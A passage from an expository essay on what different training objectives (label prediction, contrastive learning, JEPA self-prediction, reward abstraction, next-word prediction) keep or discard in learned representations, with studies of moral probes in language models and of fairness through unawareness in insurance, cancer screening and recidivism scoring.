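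In all 35 combinations of seven pretrained models and five moral foundations, posts about the foundation fell further along its direction, on average, than a baseline of ordinary social norms. The separation was often slight, ranging from about 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, with an AUC above 0.55 in every case. These figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best, which makes a positive result more likely. The evidence from steering was more consistent. In 68 of 70 cases, adding a foundation's direction shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the amount added.

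In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of six foundations (the five above plus liberty) to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. All six reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but on test sets of only 8 to 16 examples. A perfect score on 16 examples is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

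For the study's main result, Reblitz-Richardson compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, while six non-moral probes built the same way for properties such as tense and topic averaged 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but share a component that the non-moral ones lack. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether this component is moral or only emotional, since sentences about wrongdoing also tend to be emotionally charged.

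These findings are compatible, partly because the studies looked for different distinctions. Yu and colleagues separated each foundation from other foundations or from social norms, and Reblitz-Richardson separated moral sentences from neutral ones. A model could produce both results while representing kind and cruel acts as nearly the same. For example, it could recognize that rescuing a child and abandoning a child both concern care, yet barely distinguish between them. Li and colleagues looked for the distinction between such opposites.

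The measures also differ. A probe or a fitted direction can pick out one small component of a representation and ignore the rest, while Li and colleagues examined how well the arrangement of the representations matches human moral categories. Suppose a model represents each sentence by two numbers, one for topic and one for moral quality. Helping a neighbor is (10, 1), robbing a neighbor is (10, −1) and donating to a distant charity is (−10, 1). Helping and robbing are 2 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, while helping and donating are 20 apart. Overall similarity therefore groups helping a neighbor with robbing one, but a probe that uses only the second number separates right from wrong without error.

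Li and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that these representations are only weakly organized by moral category, not that the models have erased moral categories. To repair this weak organization, they isolated features for moral concepts in the model Qwen3-8B and rearranged them to match human judgments. They isolated the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They could hardly have done this if the model's activations had contained no moral information.

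Even a distinction that a model represents clearly may not affect what it does. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that 13 models have different directions for different moral systems, such as utilitarianism and deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results). But these directions can have largely interchangeable effects on the model's moral endorsements. A probe could identify which system a passage reflects, even though much of that difference doesn't affect the model's verdict.

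A moral direction may also pick up other kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good, and its test sentences vary morality and grammar independently. For example, human raters gave "I took the elevator instead of climbing the stairs" 9.57 for grammar and 1.10 for morality. A version with two or three errors scored −4.90 for grammar but 1.09 for morality. A moral probe whose output differed between the two versions would be measuring something other than morality.

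### Moral framing that a pretrained model reads but does not use

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), compared two versions of Google's language model Gemma-3-4B: a pretrained version, which had learned only to predict text, and one trained further to follow instructions. They took 100 moral dilemmas from the fictional series *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of each. They then asked the model whether the actions were justified and measured how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No".

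A linear probe distinguished sympathetic from condemning accounts with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the instruction-tuned one, but only the tuned model's answers depended measurably on which account it was given. Switching from the condemning to the sympathetic account changed the pretrained model's log-odds of "Yes" by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same switch raised the tuned model's log-odds by 12.18, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by almost 200,000.

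Interventions confirmed that the tuned model uses the framing. When the researchers copied a mid-network activation from the model's run on a condemning account into its run on a sympathetic one, the answer moved 89% of the way toward the condemning verdict. Copying in the other direction moved the answer 52% of the way toward the sympathetic verdict. The researchers also intervened on attention heads, the components that move information between words. Replacing the outputs of ten heads with their averages removed 59% of the framing effect, while doing the same to ten random heads removed none.

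The evidence about the pretrained model is weaker, because the researchers report these interventions only for the tuned one. They infer that the pretrained model doesn't use the framing because its answers didn't change and the direction for framing was almost at right angles to the direction for "Yes" against "No". A model that has learned only to continue text may also be poor at answering such questions. The framing could still affect how it continues the story, so "unused" here means unused in answering yes or no.

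It is also debatable whether the tuned model is the better judge. Both accounts describe the same event, so fairness requires a verdict that is invariant to tone. But the accounts differ in more than tone. In one example, the sympathetic version explains that the character who destroys the outside world believes every nation has agreed to exterminate his people, while the condemning version describes the destruction through the eyes of a refugee boy. A judge should give some weight to both, so the ideal model would respond to the facts in each account and ignore the tone.

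### What each condition allows in repair

Unused information is the easiest to recover, because the encoder doesn't have to change. The benefits office could give r a nonzero weight or add a new readout for sanctions. Gemma's pretrained version could already distinguish the framings, and instruction tuning then made a similar change on a larger scale.

Training a model only on outputs may still leave its internal representation poorly organized. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, September 2026) compared two ways of training models on the same 251,334 moral annotations. Training on outputs taught the models the intended judgments but left their moral categories largely unchanged, and it made them more vulnerable to prompts meant to elicit harmful behavior. Directly reorganizing the representations improved the explicit judgments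 less but made the models more robust.

Hard-to-read information needs a stronger readout or further processing, such as adding the product z₁z₂ to the code. Either may take more data and computing power than the office has. If the information is well encrypted, reading it may be impossible in practice even though the mutual information is high.

Erased information cannot be restored from the representation. The data processing inequality, which Pimentel and colleagues also use, states that I(D; t(Z)) ≤ I(D; Z) for every function t. If I(D; Z) is zero, then I(D; t(Z)) is zero too, whatever network the office trains on its codes. To recover the reason, the office has to go back to the original files and train a new encoder that keeps it. If the files never recorded the reason, or the office has deleted them and kept only the codes, it has to ask the claimants.

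## What predictive training keeps and drops

The first premise of the main argument is that training keeps the distinctions that help lower a model's loss and does not reliably keep the rest. The distinctions at risk therefore depend on what the model has to predict, which may be a label, a match between two copies of a picture, the model's own next representation, a reward or the raw input. Experiments show a less tidy pattern than the premise suggests.

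### Predicting a label

A representation is sufficient for a label Y if it allows forecasts as good as those from the full input, so that p(y|f(x)) = p(y|x) for every input x. The minimal sufficient representation is the coarsest such representation. It merges two inputs x and x' exactly when p(y|x) = p(y|x') for every value y. Merging more inputs would make the forecasts worse, as in the benefits office example, and separating more is unnecessary because the probabilities are enough for the best forecast. For a yes-or-no label, a perfect risk score is therefore a minimal sufficient representation.

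Suppose the benefits office has four equally common kinds of claimant, who have missed either one or three appointments, with or without a good reason. Claimants with one absence have a 20% chance of missing the next appointment and those with three have a 40% chance, whatever their reasons. A code that records all four kinds takes 2 bits, while the minimal sufficient code takes 1 bit because it leaves out the reason. Both codes allow the same forecasts and therefore have the same loss, so prediction loss alone does not favor dropping the reason. Any pressure to drop it must come from something else, such as a code too small to hold everything, a penalty on the amount of information in the code (the information bottleneck method), or a tendency of the training procedure.

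Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether training discards features that a task doesn't need. They made pictures in which shape, texture and color varied independently, trained standard image networks to recognize one of the three, and used linear probes to read all three from the networks' upper layers. Even before training, the probes could read every feature above chance. Training made the target feature easier to read and the other two harder, but the probes could still read those two above chance. Learning to predict labels therefore weakened the distinctions the task didn't need without erasing them, which fits the overlearning that Song and Shmatikov found in face classifiers.

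Another of their experiments complicates the claim that training keeps whatever lowers the loss. They made pictures in which two features, such as color and shape, each determined the label completely. The trained networks represented color much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. In some layers, probes read the less well represented feature less accurately than before training. That feature would have lowered the loss on its own, but it added nothing once the network used the other. In some cases, an easily computed feature even suppressed one that predicted the label better but took more computation.

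Training can weaken even a predictive distinction. For example, if caseworkers' notes explain past absences but attendance counts predict almost as well, a network may learn to rely on the counts and encode little of the notes.

### Matching altered copies of a picture

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. The engineer makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping, flipping or recoloring it, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar codes and different pictures different codes. If one copy has the code z and its partner has the code z⁺, a common loss, called InfoNCE, is

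−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ)]

Here sim measures how similar two codes are, the sum covers the partner and the copies of other pictures, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when z is much more similar to its partner than to any other code in the sum.

If the engineer recolors every copy at random, a red car might come out green in one copy and blue in the other. The best encoder then ignores color. Recording it would make the partners' codes less alike, which would raise the loss, and it wouldn't help tell the car from other pictures, since any picture can come out in any color.

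*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. It divides the facts that determine a picture into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they may change. If an encoder gives partners the same code and otherwise spreads its codes as evenly as possible, its code holds all the information about content and depends on nothing else. The engineer's choice of alterations therefore determines what counts as content, and the paper warns that this matters in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging. For example, a readout could not detect the yellow skin of jaundice from the code of an encoder trained to ignore color.

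One test of the theory used computer-generated pictures of objects under colored light. When recoloring was the only alteration, a readout of the code explained 10% of the variation in the object's hue and 1% of the variation in the hues of the spotlight and the background. When the alterations were large crops instead, the readout explained 87% of the variation in the object's hue and all of the variation in the background's hue, but only 9% of the variation in the object's position.

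The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a code with just enough room for the content. In further tests, codes with spare room also held some style. Style can also be partly predictable from content. In simulated data, a readout explained about 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, and 80% when content partly caused it. But a readout that relies on content can only predict the style that usually goes with it. If the code depends only on content, a green banana gets the same code as a yellow one, so the readout would predict yellow for both.

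Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, pointed out that an encoder invariant to color does poorly at telling red cars from yellow ones, or at recognizing birds and flowers by their colors. They also measured the effect of training for invariance to rotation. A linear readout of a standard contrastive network identified which of four orientations a picture was in 61.1% of the time. When they added rotation to the alterations used in training, this fell to 43.3%, still well above the chance level of 25%. Object recognition accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%, so testing that alone would barely have revealed the loss of information about orientation.

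The evidence on color is mixed. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that the more strongly training recolored the pictures, the less information about their colors the representations held. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) found many more color features in networks trained on labels than in contrastive ones. But *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) concluded that contrastive representations rely more on color than label-trained ones do.

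The strength of the recoloring may explain part of this disagreement. Xiao and colleagues, for example, shifted hue by at most a tenth of the color circle and left one copy in five unshifted, so paired copies often had similar colors. An encoder with spare capacity can use that similarity to match them.

*Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that many later tasks, such as identifying a bird or judging the time of day, need the color and brightness that common alterations change. Engineers can't solve this simply by leaving recoloring out. Without it, a network can match copies of an image by their colors and learns much less about the objects, as Chen, Luo and Li (2020) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*.

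Xiao and colleagues trained one shared encoder with several outputs, each invariant to every alteration except one, so the encoder had to keep information about all of them. On a test with 1,010 species of plants and animals, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 46.1%. However, the method only protects differences that correspond to an alteration the engineer thought of in advance.

### Predicting the next representation

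In self-predictive training, a model predicts its own representation of a hidden or future part of the input. The best-known design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. For video, an encoder f turns the observation at time t into the code f(Xₜ), and a predictor g uses this code to forecast the next one. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the loss as

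E‖g(f(Xₜ)) − f(Xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(f(Xₜ))

The first term is the average squared distance between the forecast and the actual next code. A model trained on this term alone can reach zero error by giving every observation the same code and always forecasting that code, but the code then contains no information about the observation. Researchers call this collapse. The term R prevents it by penalizing codes that are not spread out, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* that other versions prevent collapse by changing how the target code is computed or updated.

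The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so training can lower the error by making the encoder leave out whatever is hard to predict. Suppose R forces every number in the code to have a variance of 1. If one number records a fresh coin flip in each frame as +1 or −1, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is always 1. A number that differs between videos but stays constant within each video adds no error. If the code has room for only one of these numbers, keeping the constant one gives the lower loss.

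JEPA's designers intended this effect. It lets a model ignore details such as camera noise and the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

### The bias toward slow features

Sobal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* that a JEPA model can fail to encode the only moving object in a scene. They trained models on short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. When the noise changed in every frame, a linear probe could find the dot's position from the model's representation. When the noise differed between videos but stayed fixed within each one, the probe failed. A model trained to reconstruct the pixels kept the dot in both conditions unless the noise was very bright.

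The dot was easy to predict because the predictor received each of its movements as an input, but the fixed noise was even easier. Sobal and colleagues showed that an encoder that copies only the noise predicts perfectly and produces well-spread codes, so its loss is zero even though it represents nothing about the dot.

They suggest that a model trained on dashcam videos might similarly represent slow, predictable cloud patterns and neglect what other road users are doing. They tested only the dots, but Levy and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a JEPA model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. Whether a feature counts as slow depends on the time between observations, so a model may drop it at one frame rate and keep it at another. If the bias carries over to real scenes, models are most likely to drop brief events, such as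 a pedestrian stepping off the curb.

### A visible bit that decides the reward

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested whether self-predictive training keeps a feature that determines the right action. The study calls a feature controllable if the agent's actions change it, and relevant if it determines which action earns a reward. Pendharkar was most interested in features that are relevant but uncontrollable, as a traffic light is for a driver.

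In the main experiment, each observation was a 12-by-12-pixel image. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner showed a bit, 0 or 1, against a striped background that shifted in a regular way. The agent earned a reward when its action matched the bit. Pendharkar set the probability that the bit would stay the same from one step to the next. At 1 the bit never changed, and at 0.5 it was random at each step. The bit determined the reward at every setting, so changing the probability changed how predictable the bit was but not its relevance.

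Pendharkar compared six training objectives using identical encoders. When the bit was least predictable, a linear probe read it from the plain JEPA code with 0.51 accuracy, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Three variants that used the agent's actions reached 0.52. A separate estimate of mutual information was also essentially zero. The codes still varied along about 40 independent directions, so they had not collapsed. Accuracy rose to 1.00 when Pendharkar added the reward to the training, and reconstruction also reached 1.00.

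Enlarging the code from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised plain JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. A small amount of reward information helped much more. Accuracy was 0.72 with rewards attached to 1% of the steps, 0.77 with 2%, and 1.00 with 5%. Pendharkar's threshold for keeping the feature was 0.75.

Predictability clearly affected whether the model kept the bit. In a second environment, plain JEPA kept the bit perfectly when it never changed, but accuracy was only 0.61 when it was a coin flip. Unpredictability can't fully explain the loss, because plain JEPA also scored about 0.51 on controllable bits. A variant whose predictor received the agent's action scored about the same, even though the action and the current bit were enough to predict the next bit. The regular background may have provided enough that was easy to predict, as the fixed noise did in the dot experiment.

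Like a claimant's reason for missing an appointment, the bit determines the right action but doesn't help the forecast. Pendharkar set out to show that this kind of failure exists and did not estimate how often it occurs. The study used only small synthetic pictures and did not establish whether large pretrained models have the same problem.

### Features survive in sets

Levy and colleagues argued in October 2026 against judging each feature by its own predictability. A traffic light's next color may be impossible to predict, but its current color helps predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. A model that leaves the light out of its representation will therefore make errors in predicting what the cyclist does.

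They proved that, under certain assumptions, an ideally trained JEPA encoder represents the set of features

S* = arg max I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)), taken over all feasible sets S

Yₜ(S) stands for the values of the features in S at time t. A set is feasible if its values have the same entropy as the code. The formula picks the feasible set whose current values carry the most information about its next values. Levy and colleagues call this set the predictive closure.

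Suppose the code can hold two bits, the light is a fresh coin flip at every step, and the cyclist's next move depends only on the light's current color. Neither feature predicts its own future, but together they carry 1 bit of information about their next values, because the current light determines the cyclist's next move. If the code instead held the cyclist and a randomly flickering lamp that affects nothing, it would carry 0 bits. Training therefore favors keeping the light over the lamp, although both are equally unpredictable. But two background features that never change within a video would carry 2 bits, so if the scene contains such features, they displace both the light and the cyclist.

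Levy and colleagues tested this with videos that showed two photographs and a simulated light. At every step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability q, the light's current color determined which one was replaced; otherwise the choice was random. As q rose, probes could read the light more accurately from the code, even though its next color remained a coin flip.

In another experiment, the videos showed two pairs of photographs, and neither pair helped to predict the other. Making one pair more predictable caused the model to represent that pair better and the other pair worse, although the other pair behaved exactly as before. Whether a model keeps a morally relevant feature therefore depends on the rest of the data as well as on the feature itself, and adding a new, highly predictable sensor might cause the model to drop the feature.

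The theory also explains Pendharkar's main result. The bit was unpredictable and helped to predict nothing else, so including it could only make the forecasts worse. Unlike the bit, real features often have consequences that a model can observe. If the benefits office records only attendance, the reason for an absence may predict nothing that follows. If it also records hospital letters, claimants who were ill will tend to receive more of them, so the reason helps to predict the letters and the model is more likely to keep it. A model is most likely to drop features whose consequences are never recorded, or are recorded too late for its next prediction.

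Repairs can have side effects for the same reason. When Levy and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct one photograph, it represented that photograph's partner better but the competing pair worse. Their evidence comes from artificial collages and codes of only three numbers, chosen so that features would have to compete. It is still unknown how large these effects are in big models trained on natural video.

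### More room and a different loss

Cui and colleagues analyzed what a JEPA code with k numbers leaves out. They started from a table of how often each state follows each other state after a given action, which can be split into patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. For the version of the loss they studied, the best code keeps the k strongest patterns, and the remaining error is the sum of σᵢ² over the others. For example, if the strengths are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the code has two numbers, the remaining error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A pattern's strength reflects how closely it connects the present to the future, regardless of its moral importance.

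A self-predictive model doesn't always have to drop unpredictable features. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, studied a loss that rewards the code for its entropy:

−E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the code at time t and aₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous action. Suppose adding an independent, unpredictable feature raises the code's entropy by Δ. The first term then rises by Δ, because the feature can't be predicted, and the second falls by λΔ, so keeping the feature lowers the loss if λ is greater than 1.

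Liu and colleagues proved that such a model can recover every variable in the world's underlying state. The proof requires that the observations reveal the whole state, that the code has one number for each variable, and that the agent's actions affect the variables in sufficiently different ways. The real world has far more variables than any code has numbers, so a model would still have to drop some features. But the result shows that what a self-predictive model drops depends on the details of its loss as well as on predictability.

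### Keeping what the reward mentions

Some methods train an encoder to keep only what matters for earning a reward, often using bisimulation. Two states s and s' are bisimilar if every action a earns the same reward in both, r(s, a) = r(s', a), and is equally likely to lead from either state to each group of bisimilar states. Any sequence of actions then earns the same reward on average from both states, so an encoder can merge them without losing reward. As Pendharkar recounts, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that encoders trained this way cope much better with distractions than those trained by reconstruction.

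Bisimulation would keep Pendharkar's bit, because the same action earns a reward of 1 when the bit has one value and 0 when it has the other. Predicting well does not guarantee that a code keeps such a bit. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that two situations can lead to the same predicted observations but have different best actions, so a code can be sufficient for prediction but not for control.

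An encoder can keep everything needed to earn a reward and still drop information needed to act rightly. Suppose a benefits office trains a system to choose between a warning and a sanction, and the reward is 1 if the claimant attends the next appointment. If claimants who were ill and claimants who had no excuse respond alike to both actions, they are bisimilar and the encoder may merge them. If the office also subtracts 5 for every sanction on someone with a good excuse, the reward for a sanction differs by 5 between the two groups, and the encoder has to keep them apart. But this only works if whoever designed the reward thought of the excuse.

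In Pendharkar's results, the encoder trained with rewards kept the relevant bits with an accuracy of 1.00 and left the irrelevant ones at about 0.51. A bit was irrelevant if the reward didn't depend on it, so a morally important feature that the reward's author forgot would also count as irrelevant. If a reward captured everything of moral importance, bisimulation would erase nothing that matters morally, which is close to the case the act consequentialist has in mind.

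### Reconstruction and next-word prediction

Models that have to reproduce their input keep much more. In Pendharkar's experiment, the reconstruction model kept all four kinds of bit with an accuracy of 1.00, whether or not the reward depended on them. But the usual loss adds up the squared errors over all pixels, so how much a detail counts depends on its size and contrast. Pendharkar's patch covered 9 of 144 pixels, about 6% of the picture. A distant face of 10 by 10 pixels in a 1,000 by 1,000 photograph covers 0.01%, and a model can blur it with almost no increase in the loss. Sobal and colleagues mention disappearing objects as a known weakness of reconstruction.

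Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. They can therefore treat two passages as the same without losing accuracy only if each possible continuation is as likely after one as after the other. Suppose two stories differ only in whether a character committed a crime under threat. Keeping track of this difference may not help a model that predicts re-arrest, but it probably helps a language model, because later sentences about blame, guilt or forgiveness are likely to depend on it.

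The gain may still be small. If the threat affects what follows in only one passage out of 1,000, and knowing about it saves 2 bits there, the average saving is 0.002 bits per passage. A model with limited capacity might use it for something more common. The loss also gives no weight to differences that never affect what people write, such as harm to victims whom nobody mentions. This argument is based only on the form of the loss, but it fits the finding that the pretrained version of Gemma encoded whether a story was sympathetic or condemning.

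### The objectives compared

The table shows what each training objective favors and what an encoder with limited capacity may lose. Real networks often keep more than their task needs, so a particular model may retain information that the third column lists as at risk. The experiments on self-prediction and reward tracked dots, bits and photographs in small artificial scenes, so applying their results to moral distinctions is an inference from how the objectives work. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

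| Objective | What lowers the loss | What training may drop | Example at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label prediction | Differences that change the probability of the label | Differences that leave this probability the same, and predictive ones that an easier feature makes redundant | The reason for an absence, if the label is the next absence |
| Matching altered copies | Differences that survive every alteration | Whatever the alterations change | A patient's yellow skin, if training recolors the pictures |
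| Self-prediction (JEPA) | Sets of features that predict their own future | Unpredictable features that predict nothing else, and fast ones that compete with slow ones | A pedestrian stepping off the curb |
| Reward-based abstraction | Differences that change present or future rewards | Everything the reward leaves out | A good excuse, if the reward counts only attendance |
| Reconstruction | Visible differences, in proportion to their size and contrast | Small or faint details | A distant face |
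| Next-word prediction | Differences that change what people write next | Differences that writers rarely or never mention | Harm to victims whom nobody describes |

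## Leaving the protected attribute out

Among the usual sources of invariance in models used to judge people, only a missing data column guarantees any invariance by itself. Developers sometimes deliberately delete race, sex or another protected attribute so that the model can't treat people differently because of it. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes.

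Let A be the protected attribute and X the rest of the input. A "blind" model computes its score from X alone, so two people with the same X get the same score whatever their groups. But the score is not necessarily independent of A, and one group can still score much higher than another on average.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, raised both of the main objections to this idea, which they discussed as "fairness through blindness". Other columns still carry the attribute, and the model can no longer interpret those columns differently for different groups. They proposed instead that a classifier should treat two people similarly to the extent that they are similar for the task at hand. Formally, the outcome probabilities of two people x and y may differ by at most d(x, y), a publicly debated measure of how different they are. They noted that comparing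 people from different groups may take human insight and knowledge of the field, so their method needs the information that blindness removes.

*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) traces the current definition of unawareness to Dwork and colleagues and to three later papers, one of them by Kusner and colleagues. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) dismissed the approach as naive and ineffective. But Kusner and colleagues observed that the approach, first proposed as a baseline, had since gained support.

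### Other columns still carry the attribute

A redundant encoding is a way of predicting a protected attribute from other features. Dwork and colleagues gave the example of a Facebook profile, where deleting the fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in almost certainly doesn't hide that the user is gay, because researchers had already predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Redlining, which is denying financial services to neighborhoods because their residents are poor or not white, relies on address as a redundant encoding.

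Many weak proxies can together reveal a protected attribute, even if no single feature is a strong one. Suppose two groups are equally common, and each of many yes-or-no features is true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A guess about a person's group based on one feature is right 60% of the time. If the features are otherwise unrelated, a guess based on the majority of 11 features is right 75% of the time, and one based on the majority of 101 features is right about 98% of the time. A record of several years of purchases or web visits can easily hold that many weak clues, and the networks that recognized patients' race showed that an X-ray can too.

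The data used in real decisions contain many clues to protected attributes. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, list postal codes, employment history and spending patterns as proxies for race in credit scoring. They also report that audits of hiring models found that applicants' schools and extracurricular activities reintroduced gender. If a group's members repaid less often in the past, for whatever reason, a model that isn't given group membership can still lower its loss by giving weight to such proxies.

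An engineer might therefore delete the proxies too. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) call this suppression in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to determine how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected attribute to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify using it anyway. Proxies may also carry morally relevant information. In the benefits office, the number of hospital letters is a proxy for disability, but it is also the only column that indicates who may have had a good reason for missing an appointment. Deleting it would make disability harder to infer, but it would also make it harder to spare sick claimants from sanctions.

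Leaving the attribute out can even create a disparity that doesn't otherwise exist. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive but knows the color of their cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents.

Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each drives aggressively. Aggressive drivers have a 20% chance of an accident, and calm drivers have a 10% chance. In the first group only the aggressive drivers own red cars, while in the second everyone does. Two thirds of all red-car owners are then aggressive, so their accident rate is 16.7%, against 10% for everyone else. An insurer that prices by color alone charges the second group for a 16.7% risk and the first group for an average of 13.3%, although the true average is 15% in both. If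 the insurer also knew each driver's group, it would learn that a red car indicates aggressive driving only in the first group, and it would charge both groups for an average risk of 15%. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear version of the example, predicting from color and race together is equivalent to predicting from aggressiveness.

### The same record can mean different things

The insurer went wrong because a red car was evidence of aggressive driving in one group but not in the other. The same problem can arise in medicine when doctors keep better records for some patients than for others.

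Suppose a clinic serves two groups of patients and uses a model to decide whom to screen for a cancer. In both groups, people with an affected relative have a 17% risk, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Doctors record every family history in the first group, so a person there with none on file has a 2% risk. In the second group, doctors often fail to ask, and one in five people with no family history on file has an affected relative. The average risk among those with none on file is therefore 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%.

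The first group makes up 80% of the people with no family history on file, and the second group 20%. A model without group as an input gives all of them the average risk, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%. If the clinic screens people whose risk is at least 4%, it screens none of them, even though the second group's risk is 5%. The score is calibrated for these people as a whole, since 2.6% of them develop the cancer, but it is too high for the first group and about half the true risk for the second.

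In general, the best blind forecast is a weighted average of the groups' risks:

p(y|x) = Σₐ p(a|x) p(y|x, a)

Here p(a|x) is the share of group a among people with record x. Deleting the attribute reduces accuracy unless p(y|x, a) is the same for every group, which would mean the rest of the record already contains everything the attribute could add to the forecast.

The formula also shows that the stronger one of the two objections to blindness is, the weaker the other becomes. If other columns reveal the group, p(a|x) is close to 0 or 1 and the blind forecast is close to the right one for each group. Blindness erases the distinction completely only when it hides the group. Suppose 90% of the first group live in the north of the city and 90% of the second group in the south. Among 10,000 people with no family history on file, 2,600 live in the south, 800 from the first group and 1,800 from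 the second. Their average risk is 4.1%, so a clinic whose model uses postcode would screen all of them. Using this proxy defeats the purpose of deleting the attribute, but it also prevents most of the harm.

A column recording whether a doctor ever asked about family history would work better than either postcode or group. Suppose doctors asked everyone in the first group and half of the second. The people they asked have a 2% risk, and the 1,000 they never asked have an 8% risk. The table compares what the clinic can do with each kind of information.

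| What the model knows besides the empty family-history field | People screened, of 10,000 | Future cancers among them, of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | 2,600 | 106 |
| Group | 2,000 | 100 |
| Whether a doctor asked | 1,000 | 80 |

If the model's inputs include whether a doctor asked, the clinic can leave out group membership without making the forecast less accurate.

Dwork and colleagues give an example from hiring in which the most talented students in a minority group go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who uses a background in economics as a sign of talent will choose the less talented members of the minority. It might still hire the two groups at equal rates, so comparing hiring rates would not reveal the mistake.

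### Family history and race in cancer prediction

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States. Most had joined a long-running cancer study through community health centers, and none had a history of colorectal cancer when they joined. About 69% were Black and 31% white.

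Family history appeared to be less reliable for Black participants. They were less likely than white participants to report a relative with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer that they didn't know, although their own cancer rate over the next ten years was slightly higher (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history multiplied the odds of developing the cancer by 1.74 for white participants, but had almost no effect for Black participants, whose odds were multiplied by 0.98.

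Zink and colleagues then built two models from the risk factors in a standard US screening tool. One left race out, and the other included it both as a factor of its own and in combination with family history, so that family history could count differently for each group. Without the combination, the second model would only add a fixed amount for race and would still give family history the same weight in every group.

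The model without race multiplied the odds by 1.26 for anyone who reported a family history, which was too little for white participants and too much for Black ones. In the model with race, a reported family history multiplied a white participant's odds by 1.80. A Black participant's odds, with or without a reported family history, were about 1.4 times those of a white participant without one. In Technion Canada's *Considering Race In Colon Cancer Prediction Reduces Disparities*, Emma Pierson explains that leaving race out tells the algorithm to "pretend that family history is equally useful for everyone".

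The blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half it rated as highest risk, which is less than their share of the study. When the model included race, they made up 74.4%. A clinic that offered screening to the higher-risk half would therefore have offered it to more Black patients if it used the model that included race.

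The model's ability to rank people by risk hardly changed. Among Black participants, the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611. Reading family history correctly also cannot explain the whole shift. About 93% of participants reported no known family history, so most of the change probably came from the second model assigning higher risk to Black participants in general. Unrecorded family histories may explain part of that difference, but Zink and colleagues also point to unequal screening, access to care and environmental causes. The results held when they controlled for education, income and insurance, and when they coded "don't know" differently. The study is good evidence that a blind model can misjudge a group's risk, but weaker evidence about how much of the error comes from poor records.

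### Sex and the risk of reoffending

Many US courts and probation offices use scores that estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Men are arrested again more often than women, so a score that ignores sex can be too high for women. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found this in a 2016 study of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal probation officers use. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, the tool predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's likelihood of reoffending. It could therefore rank women's risk roughly correctly and still score each of them too high.

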